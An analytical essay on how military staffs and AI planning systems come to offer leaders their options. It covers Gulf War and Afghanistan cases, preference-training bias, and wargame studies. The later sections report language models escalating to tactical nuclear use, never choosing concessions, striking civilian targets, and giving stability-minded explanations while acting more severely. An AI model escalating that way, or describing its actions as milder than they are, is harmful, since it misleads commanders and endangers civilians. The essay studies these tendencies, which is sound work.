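A second group of planners had written a detailed option in less than two weeks. The Air Force already had the aircraft and weapons for it. The plan changed a good deal before it became the basis of the campaign that began in January. The Marines held back at least half of their flights to support their own troops later, and the Navy kept control of the flights that defended its ships. Two days before the war, Schwarzkopf demanded that B-52s bomb Iraq's Republican Guard from the start.

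Warden's group were airmen, and their plan made air power the main weapon, as Halperin's idea of organizational essence would predict. Asking a rival group can give leaders a wider range of options, but the list may be just as biased as before.

The plan for a ground offensive developed differently. In late September Bush asked for a briefing on how to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. At short notice, Schwarzkopf's staff wrote a plan for the forces already in the region, including one Army corps. Major General Robert Johnston presented it around 10 October. After air attacks, the Army would advance "up the middle" into the Iraqi defences while Marines landed from the sea. Powell and Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, asked about going around the Iraqis to the west. Johnston replied that, on a first analysis, the ground there would not support heavy armour. He also warned that Schwarzkopf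 needed three more heavy divisions.

Scowcroft was "appalled" and thought the briefers sounded like people who did not want to fight. Cheney told his own staff to write an alternative, which would put troops in western Iraq to draw attention away from the main attack. He later said he had wanted to send a message that "one way or another we're going to get an option". Powell flew to the Gulf, where Schwarzkopf told him a better offensive would need twice the force. On 30 October, about three weeks after the briefing, Bush agreed to raise the number of troops from 230,000 to 500,000.

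In February 1991 the Army's main attack went around the Iraqi defences to the west, which showed that heavy armour could cross that ground, at least along the route the Army chose. The attack did not follow the plan from Cheney's group, which mainly put pressure on the original staff. The staff's first plan was also weaker than it needed to be because Schwarzkopf had written it for the forces he had. Sending a second corps to the Gulf took a presidential decision, and doubling the force made a different kind of attack possible. Reluctance may have played a part in the October plan, as Scowcroft suspected, but even a willing staff might have struggled to write a good plan for one corps in so little time.

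### The Afghanistan review of 2009

President Barack Obama's review of the war in Afghanistan was mainly an argument about how many more troops to send. In the autumn of 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, offered three options: roughly 10,000, 40,000 or 85,000 troops. He favoured 40,000. The services could not readily supply 85,000, and a force of 10,000 would mostly have trained Afghan forces.

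This list looks like Allison's "one real alternative framed by two extremes", but it could have been written without anyone trying to steer the president. Davidson and colleagues found that planners short of time often work out a single preferred course in detail and add less developed "high" and "low" versions.

Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller commitment, and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped him develop an option for about 20,000 troops to train Afghans and hunt insurgents. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *Obama's Wars* (2010) that Cartwright's superior, Admiral Mike Mullen, did not want to send this option to the White House, and that Obama had to insist on seeing it. Gates, by then Secretary of Defense, suggested a figure between Cartwright's and McChrystal's. Obama settled on 30,000 and announced it on 1 December, three months after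 McChrystal had sent in his assessment of the war. Nearly all the troops had arrived by the following September.

The 30,000 figure easily passes the test, since the forces carried it out. But it was a smaller version of what McChrystal had asked for, so it shows that he had no fixed minimum and gives little evidence about whether a wider search would have found a different approach. Nobody tried Cartwright's option, but it is still useful evidence about service interests, because a senior officer wrote an option that most of his colleagues opposed.

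### What helps a leader to widen the list

How quickly leaders can get a new option depends most on whether the forces for it already exist. Warden's group needed no new aircraft, and in 1962 McNamara and Gilpatric could outline a blockade in 40 minutes because the Navy already had the ships. The ground offensive against Iraq had to wait for a second corps to arrive. In August 1990 Schwarzkopf estimated that building up enough ground forces to attack would take eight to ten months, and the ground attack began a little under seven months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Limited nuclear options took years because they required new targeting work and better command centres.

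Time helps only if the leader uses it, as Bush did by returning to the Gulf plans repeatedly over five months. Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger raised the nuclear plans with him in July 1970, and by 1974 Watergate was taking up most of his attention. Kissinger persisted, but he could not order the Joint Chiefs to write anything.

Advisers who know what to ask also help. Powell, a serving general, and Scowcroft, a retired one, asked about going west around the Iraqi army. A president without such advisers might have disliked the "up the middle" plan but not known what was wrong with it.

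Rival planners need information as well as permission. Kaysen could count Soviet bases because he had intelligence estimates. In March 1970, Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Its commander reported afterwards that the briefers had deliberately left out certain aspects of the plan. Powell's order to Owens to stop freelancing could have had a similar effect, since it would have sent every request back through the staff whose list Cheney wanted to supplement.

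### The case against improvised options

Officers have good reasons to distrust plans written in a hurry by outsiders. Troops need transport, fuel, food and medical care, and planners can easily leave the people who supply these out of a troop total. After months of debate over Afghanistan, as Davidson and colleagues recount, the Pentagon asked for 4,500 of these "enablers" on top of the agreed total. Obama replied, "I'm done with this!" and his deputy national security adviser doubted that the enablers were necessary. Gates later wrote that he came closer to resigning that day than at any other time as defense secretary.

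Units sent to one region are unavailable in another, and a small group of outsiders may not know which other plans depend on them. Civilians may assume that sending fewer troops means fewer casualties, while officers are taught that a larger force puts each soldier at less risk. A military staff has lawyers who check targets against the laws of war, and leaders who bypass the staff may end up under different rules. In the late 1990s, according to a former White House official, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against al-Qaeda. The Clinton administration gave most of the work against al-Qaeda to the CIA, which operated under different legal limits.

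Powell's objection to Instant Thunder was sound, even though it also suited him as an Army general. He told Bush in October 1990 that he could not promise that an air campaign alone would get the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. He also worried that the plan offered politicians an easy option that did not exist. Warden's group had planned six days of bombing, but it went on for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and the Iraqi army was still in Kuwait. Iraq had by then accepted a Soviet proposal for a conditional withdrawal, so bombing might eventually have been enough, but six days of it clearly was not.

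### The limits of famous cases

These cases are well known partly because the leaders fought their staffs and then talked about it. The account of Cheney's motives in October 1990, for example, comes from his own later interview. If a leader never asks for more options, nobody finds out what else was possible. Like Allison's famous failures, the three cases therefore cannot show how often staffs leave out workable options. All three are also American, and a country with fewer forces would have less to build a new option from.

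Less successful attempts are easier to overlook. In 1969 Kissinger set up a group to review military plans for a "savage, decisive blow" against North Vietnam. The National Security Archive reports that he told its members to start "without any preconceptions at all". Planners are unlikely to get an order much closer to open search, but Nixon never ordered the attack. Davidson and colleagues describe a case from George W. Bush's presidency, when he was considering intervention to stop the killing in Darfur, in western Sudan. His military advisers would not discuss options without a formal request, and civilian officials never made one because they expected it to leak.

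## How an AI planner comes to write the options it does

Leaders who wanted an option their staff had not offered usually had to find other planners, who then needed days, weeks or years to develop one. An AI planner can produce a list of options in seconds. Whether that list covers a wider range depends on how developers built the system and what users give it to work with.

Most recent AI planners use a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it on examples, adjusting its internal numbers to make some continuations more probable. This can leave the model with a training tendency, a consistent leaning towards certain outputs that comes from its training and not from the case it is given. For example, a model might propose bombing for every problem involving guns, even when the facts favour something else.

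A model can also answer the same request inconsistently. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant which military documents it could usefully summarize, and on another day got extra suggestions for no apparent reason. Repeating a request is enough to reveal inconsistency, but to find a tendency learned in training, someone has to change the facts and see whether the answer changes as it should.

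### Experimental and fielded systems

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early AI planner of the same name from the US Army Research Laboratory. A "course of action", or COA, is the Army's term for an option. The commander supplied the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a plan within seconds. The commander could then ask for changes. The researchers tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the researchers published the full instructions they gave it, so outsiders can trace what shaped its options. COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, when researchers took it to a large exercise in California (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to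 strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026).

More ambitious planners exist as designs. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system for the kind of staff work the South Korean military does. It would read a superior's orders, analyse the terrain, generate options and test them in simulated battles. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) describes a model trained on military and strategic writing. The paper reports good test results, but it also reports 2 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training text and 2.048 trillion tokens processed, which would mean the model went through all the text about a thousand times. The paper is safer to read as a proposal than as evidence of how a working system performs.

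The best-known system in service is the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software and helps headquarters follow a battle and choose targets. The Marine Corps made it available to all its commands in October 2026, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system had reached full operational capability, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

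Some commands also use AI to prepare options. General Randall Reed of US Transportation Command told DefenseScoop (2026) that AI let his staff generate options "faster and sooner" for the head of Strategic Command. His examples were mostly about moving forces, such as predicting when rough seas would slow a shipment.

The Pentagon announced a broader system, Agent Network, in June 2026. The Department of War promises software agents that scan intelligence and turn it into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", as it put it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. People would still choose and strike the targets. MeriTalk reports that the network should also support operational planning. The announcement mentions testing during "development and fielding", so commanders may not rely on the network yet.

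An earlier project, Thunderforge, comes closer to full planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would draft operations plans, run automated wargames and compare the results. Indo-Pacific Command began working on it in early 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft as contractors, according to Defense One (2025).

These announcements do not disclose the systems' instructions, permitted actions or scoring rules. *Beyond Targeting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public discussion of such tools has rested on "mostly vague notions" of how armed forces might apply them. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want more information from the Super Intelligence Office, as the office behind Agent Network is now called. The account below therefore draws mainly on published research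 systems, and fielded ones may work differently.

### The text a model learns from

A general-purpose model first learns from a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet. If most writing about coastal guns describes bombing them, a model that learns to predict such writing will give bombing a high probability. It may give a night raid a low probability even where a raid would work better.

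The company that builds the model chooses this text, and an armed force that buys access usually has no say in it. Park and colleagues cite reports that Maven has used Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, to analyse intelligence and help prioritize targets. Johansson and Riihonen describe a NATO research group watching for invented facts and political bias in civilian models.

A developer can choose military text instead. The collection that Imanov and colleagues describe is 34 per cent strategic studies, 26 per cent doctrine (an armed force's official guidance on how to fight), 21 per cent campaign histories, 12 per cent geopolitical analysis and 7 per cent declassified assessments. The campaign histories cover about 4,650 operations, roughly 85 per cent of them from the Second World War, Afghanistan and Iraq. Histories also record mainly what armies did, and there is far less text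 about raids that a staff considered and dropped or crises that a government handled by waiting.

A model can also lengthen the list by drawing on the writing of many services and countries. It can suggest a raid that nobody on the staff has rehearsed, though the staff would still have to turn that idea into an option.

Some military users want more control over training. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes WarClaw, an assistant from the veteran-founded company EdgeRunner AI. Former operators and other experts trained it on military tasks, as part of a move towards smaller, custom models. This gives the armed forces more influence over what the model learns, but the model then learns from people with similar careers.

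### How a taste for the familiar narrows the list

After a language model's initial training, developers usually ask people to compare or rate answers. The developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model to write answers the reward model scores highly. They control this stage by choosing the raters and telling them what to look for.

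Raters may also reward familiar text without being asked to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer such text, and that this makes trained models less varied. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a model without preference training gave it a higher probability.

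Their explanation can be written as a short formula. Let p be the probability the model gave an answer before preference training. The reward is then:

reward = true merit + α log p

Here α measures how much raters favour the familiar. Training looks for the highest average reward, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best solution is:

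new probability ∝ p^γ × exp(true merit / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. If several answers have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the original probability raised to the power γ. Any preference for familiar answers makes α positive and γ greater than one, which favours answers that were already common.

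Suppose a model originally proposes bombing the coastal guns with probability 0.6, escorting the ships with probability 0.3 and a night raid with probability 0.1. All three options have equal merit, and α equals β, so the power is two. We square each probability and divide each result by the sum of the squares, 0.46.

| Option | Before preference training | Squared | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
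| Bombing | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Escort | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Night raid | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the president's staff ask for five separate drafts, the chance that at least one proposes a raid is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, before preference training and 1 − 0.978⁵, or about 10 per cent, afterwards. The staff would then need 24 drafts to get back to 41 per cent, and after reading five versions of the bombing plan they might reasonably assume that there were no other options.

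A better option can overcome this handicap, but it needs a larger advantage in merit. With no preference for the familiar, the raid would need an advantage of β × ln 6, or about 1.8β, for the model to propose it as often as bombing. With a power of two, it would need β × ln 36, or about 3.6β.

The example treats each option as one fixed text, although a model could describe a raid in thousands of ways. It also assumes that training reaches the best solution exactly, that the bias follows the logarithm of p, and that the five drafts are independent. The power of two is only an illustration. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two models supplied the original probabilities, but γ also depends on β. Imanov and colleagues report a β of 0.02 for their military model. If the formula held there, an α of 0.02 would be enough to square the probabilities.

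Later training does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained on example answers can give answers that are too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data. It still treats human preferences as a cause of narrowing, and notes that even a perfectly accurate reward model can preserve the raters' bias. Collecting more ratings from similar people would therefore not remove that bias.

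### What a different request can recover

The lost options may still be in the model. Zhang and colleagues recovered many of them by asking for several answers at once, each with its probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a model asked for one joke typically gives a particular well-known one, while the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set.

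In creative writing, verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with probabilities, made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. It recovered 66.8 per cent of the diversity the model had before its later training, and larger models gained more. But the special wording may matter less than asking for a list. On poems, the diversity score was 11.4 for single requests, 18.3 for a plain list and 21.9 for a list with probabilities, so the plain list gave about two-thirds of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent for coverage with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt.

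If a new request fully restored the original probabilities in our example, five drafts would again have a 41 per cent chance of including the raid. The staff could also ask only for options to which the model assigns a low probability, since Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers as they lowered the permitted probability. But these tests used poems, stories, jokes and simple questions. A varied list of military options may include many that would fail.

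Developers can intervene earlier, during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep good but rare answers in the training data, or reward novelty along with usefulness. These methods require access to the model's training, whereas a commander can change a request in a minute.

### Doctrine and plans supplied with the request

An AI planner also works from documents that its developers or users give the model. COA-GPT's instructions included short extracts from Army doctrine. The extracts named six forms of manoeuvre, such as the flank attack and the frontal attack, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. Such extracts help a model write plans that officers recognize and can carry out, but they also suggest which kinds of plan to write.

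An AI planner can be built to rely entirely on the documents it is given. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration, developed with US Army University, in which several language model agents helped write fictional orders for training exercises. Each agent answered questions only from its own files, such as a list of units or a description of the terrain, which makes it harder for an agent to invent units. But if the president's staff gave such a system a list of forces that left out the marines' helicopters, nothing in its files would lead it to propose a night raid.

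The staff can fix that by adding a page, but doctrine that a developer has trained into the model is much harder to change. Imanov and colleagues add a penalty during training when the model's text moves away from key doctrinal principles. Experts then choose the better plan in each of 12,340 pairs, judging both quality and adherence to doctrine. They report that consistency with doctrine rose from 84 to 91 per cent during this last stage. Part of that doctrine concerns the laws of war, which a commander would want the model to follow. But the same training could also make the model avoid a lawful plan that is merely unusual.

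Doctrine can also shape an AI planner's picture of the enemy. Park and colleagues propose training a model on where the enemy's doctrine places its units, such as artillery behind high ground, and using it to estimate where unseen units are. If the enemy departs from its doctrine, the planner may reject a good route because it expects artillery there.

### The actions the software permits

COA-GPT could give a unit only two kinds of command. It could tell the unit to move to a point on the map and fight any enemy it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The instructions required the model to give every friendly unit a command, and each unit followed that command until the battle ended or a new plan arrived.

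The doctrine extracts described defence and withdrawal, but the software had no command for either. The model could have approximated them by sending a unit backwards or to where it already stood. It could not write a plan in which a unit waited an hour and then attacked. Human feedback could redirect the aircraft or split the force in two, but it could not add a third command. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this coarse control may explain why COA-GPT's plans led to more friendly unit losses than did the other methods they tested, which could issue new commands throughout the battle.

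The map can impose similar limits. Hans and colleagues' system reduces terrain to a network of points and finds several routes between them, so it cannot propose a path that the network leaves out. They had good reason to simplify, because language models misread descriptions of terrain and had trouble processing detailed maps.

Park and colleagues write that current AI can "generate all possible CoA options" when given data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. But their design covers only military operations and leaves out strategy, because strategy involves diplomacy and politics. A planner built this way might list every way to attack the coastal guns without including an offer to the government that owns them.

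Programmers write the menu of actions that an AI planner can choose from, and the people who commission the software decide what the menu should cover. The menu is probably the easiest limit on the planner's options to check, since a commander can ask to see it. Rewording a request will not produce an action that isn't on the menu.

### Scores and simulators

Once a system has drafted several options, it may test them in a simulated battle and put the best first. The ranking depends on how the battle is scored. In COA-GPT's test battles, a plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. Each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge subtracted 10.

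Suppose that the enemy withdraws and all 16 friendly units cross without a fight. That plan scores 16 × 10 = 160. Another plan gets all 16 across, destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 10 of its own, so it scores:

160 + 170 − 100 = 230

The battle scores higher, despite the losses. This suited the mission, which was to destroy all hostile forces, but it would not suit a president who wanted as few deaths as possible. COA-GPT ran these simulations only after a person had approved a plan, so the score did not determine which drafts people saw. A system that ranked drafts by score could leave the bloodless crossing off the list.

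Park and colleagues would rank drafts by chance of success, expected damage and reliability. They want to replace today's rule-based simulations with a model trained on doctrine, past battles and plans that experts had judged best. Such a model would have few examples for assessing an unusual plan. If "reliability" means confidence in the prediction, an unfamiliar plan would also score lower because it is unfamiliar.

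Their design tests friendly options against the enemy's most likely course of action, which can favour plans that depend on a correct guess. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the garrison guarding the coastal guns stays indoors at night. The raid would succeed 90 per cent of the time if the garrison is indoors, but only 20 per cent of the time if it is on patrol. Bombing would succeed 70 per cent of the time either way. The raid is better in the likely case, by 90 per cent to 70. Over both cases, however, the raid's chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so bombing is better. A system that tested only the likely case and reported only its top-ranked option would leave out bombing, the safer plan.

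Developers can also use scores during training. The system attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with an earlier system that had learned the same river crossing through 112,000 simulated battles. A staff can change a score that only ranks finished drafts and run the ranking again, but a system trained on a score keeps the tendencies it learned even if nobody uses that score any more.

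Simulators may soon have more influence over which options commanders see. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports a senior Air Force official's forecast that AI will transform military wargames in the coming years. A commander who doubts the scoring can ask for the lowest-ranked drafts, if the system has kept them.

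## What experiments show about language models as military planners

Training, documents, software and scoring could each narrow the options an AI planner writes, but experiments are needed to show whether they do. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises since 2024. In nearly all these tests, they wrote the list of possible actions and recorded which ones the model picked. The results are good evidence of what models recommend, but weaker evidence of which options they would write.

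### Choosing from a menu and writing one

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which one country declares a border treaty void and its neighbour replies that the matter is settled. The disputed area has valuable resources, and the first country's analysts think it could at least match its neighbour's forces there. The model can recommend either accepting the treaty or quickly sending troops to occupy the area and then negotiating. It cannot recommend negotiating without sending troops, so its answer doesn't show whether it would have thought of that option.

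Fixed menus are useful because researchers can change one fact at a time and score hundreds of thousands of answers without reading them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) adds that leaders also choose among courses of action that planners have prepared. But an AI planner would prepare those courses of action rather than choose among them.

In the example of the coastal guns, one model might choose a night raid whenever somebody lists it beside bombing and escorting ships, but never propose a raid itself. Another might list all three options and recommend bombing every time. The first model would score higher on a multiple-choice test, although only the second would have given the president a list that included the raid.

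Rivera and colleagues began this line of research in 2024 by having five language models run invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful ones were more common. It also reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

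Later studies have used newer models and a wider range of tasks. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how often models attacked civilian targets. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play against each other in nuclear crises. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared models' choices with those of students in the same exercises. All three studies used fixed menus of options. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) did too, giving eight models the same eight actions to choose from in a dispute over Greenland.

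| Study | Models | Menu | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | Seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two or three actions | 400 scenarios, expanded to 66,473 questions |
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 30 actions, up to three per turn | 90 simulations of 14 turns |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 30 actions | 21 games, 329 turns in all |
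| Solopova and colleagues | Six, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 | Three to six actions in each of three categories | Four exercises, 108 decisions to compare with students' |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two to five actions | 9,514 prompts, each run five times |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

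### Leanings towards force

Payne's games, in which two models led rival nuclear powers, produced the most alarming figures. On each turn, each model forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, although random choice would have picked one 27 per cent of the time. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

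The unused concessions matter more for writing options than the nuclear strikes do. The models could choose to make concessions but never did in about 650 choices. A planner with the same tendency might leave concessions out when writing its own list of options for a losing leader.

But the games encouraged this behaviour. Each game had a winner, one of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant profile, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The software also replaced some choices with more extreme ones to simulate accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because the software had replaced a less extreme choice.

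In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its matches against other models and itself. It was also one of the eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, where every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers about escalation. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games that long (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest probably comes from playing a continuing game, in which a model may be losing to an opponent that has already escalated.

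Deadlines also seem to make nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the difference. Giving the model the same crisis with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline was the cause.

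Drinkall simulated an air war among six unnamed countries, all run by the same model. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. At least one such strike occurred in about two-thirds of Llama's simulations, a third of GPT-4o's and a sixth of Gemini's. These strikes were a small share of what the models did. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns could choose:

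6 × 3 × 14 = 252 actions

Five of the 30 actions were civilian strikes, so choosing at random would have produced 42 of them per simulation. Even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4 per cent of the possible total. The models mostly avoided these actions, but not reliably enough for a commander to trust their choices without checking them.

The menu included attacks on a refugee camp, a hospital and a religious gathering, and half of its actions were strikes of some kind. Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. A human staff with lawyers would be unlikely to list an attack on a refugee camp as an option. This experiment could not show whether a language model would do so unprompted. The newer studies did not count strikes on civilians, so they don't show whether later models do better.

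The average harm per strike also grew as the simulations went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in a strike on each civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station or power plant. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Solopova and colleagues saw a similar change in newer models, which all chose more severe actions in the second round of an exercise than in the first. But the students escalated too, so the growing severity may partly be a reasonable response to a worsening situation.

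Those models' explanations emphasized stability, coordination and reducing risk, even as their actions became more severe. An officer who read only the reasons given for an option could therefore underestimate how forceful it was.

These studies don't show that all language models favour force. In the 2026 benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its answers, but it recommended nuclear use in 1.9 per cent, the highest rate of any model. The models used force far more readily in long, competitive games than in answers to single questions, so a military staff would need to test an AI planner in the kind of exchange they intended to use it for.

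### Differences between models

Researchers have found differences between models in each generation they tested. In the 2025 benchmark, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A year later, Jensen and colleagues could distinguish 27 of the 28 pairs of models by their answers about escalation. Two Chinese models also differed, with Baidu's ERNIE recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons in 8 per cent of cases and GLM in 23 per cent.

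Studies have consistently found differences between models, but they have ranked the models much less consistently. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the more escalatory models in the 2025 benchmark, but Gemini 2.5 chose the fewest civilian strikes in Drinkall's simulations. A model's ranking can also change with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. On whether a country should build nuclear weapons at all, nearly every answer was no, so the models barely differed. A buyer therefore could not assume that a model that was cautious on one kind of problem would be cautious on every other kind.

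Recommendations can also vary with the country being advised. In the 2026 benchmark, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the 2025 benchmark covered force in general and the 2026 benchmark covered nuclear weapons.

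Such differences may reflect countries' actual nuclear policies rather than prejudice. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A planner that ignored those facts would plan less well. Drinkall avoided this difficulty by leaving the countries unnamed and changing only the region, and found no clear regional effect on civilian strikes, although Gemini 2.5 chose dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

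Wording had a smaller effect than the choice of country. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly raised the share of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. All their prompts were in English, but they cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

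### Different answers to the same question

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

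This does not mean that the answers were random. GLM recommended nuclear threats or use in 23 per cent of its answers. If it had a 23 per cent chance of doing so on every run of every prompt, the share of prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers would be:

1 − 0.77⁵ − 0.23⁵ = 0.73

The actual share was 34 per cent. GLM's answers therefore depended heavily on the prompt, but chance still played a large part. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear answers came from prompts where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. A staff that asked such a model only once might mistake one possible answer for the advice it would give every time.

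Inconsistency is a fault in an adviser but could be useful in a planner, because the president would have more to choose from if five runs produced five different plans. The benchmark cannot show how often that would happen, since its models could only choose among options that somebody else had written.

### What models propose beyond the menu

One small part of the benchmark comes closer to testing how models write options. Jensen and colleagues reran 17 prompts on all eight models with an extra choice, "None of the above", and asked any model that chose it to recommend something else. The models rejected the listed options in 40 of 136 answers. The rate was 19 per cent for answers about escalation and 39 per cent for the others.

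Two of the researchers then independently compared each proposal with the original menu, without knowing which model had written it. In 28 of the 40 cases, at least one researcher judged the proposal closest to the option that the same model had usually chosen before, and in 20 cases both did. Of the other 12 proposals, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The models rarely proposed anything entirely new and tended to combine listed options or attach conditions, such as offering talks backed by pressure or holding a tougher measure in reserve.

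Jensen and colleagues take this as support for their menus, since most of the alternatives resembled options already listed. That is reasonable for a test of preferences, but in planning, adding a condition can create a different option. If a researcher put the 1962 proposals for striking Cuba with and without warning into a single category, "use of conventional force", the researcher would lose a distinction that mattered to Kennedy.

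The arms-control menu offered only cooperation or refusal. In 14 of 24 answers, the models rejected both and proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Models from several companies therefore found the same gap in the menu and filled it in the same way. This is only slight evidence that different models tend to produce the same ideas, because the test used just three arms-control prompts and a conditional agreement is an obvious middle course. The models had also read the menu before proposing anything, which may have kept their proposals close to it.

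### The Air Force's trials

In trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has tested software that writes military options. In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, software from six companies and an Air Force team helped crews match weapons to targets. A Space Force general told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to write three.

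Other reports of the same trial give very different figures. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* says machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The Department of War reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. These figures probably measure different things. Three hundred solutions to a weapon-matching problem may include many small variations on the same attack.

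The machine's options also needed checking. The general said that not all of them were viable, and gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. The Department of War mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time; one adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, somebody would have to find 90 invalid options in a list of 300.

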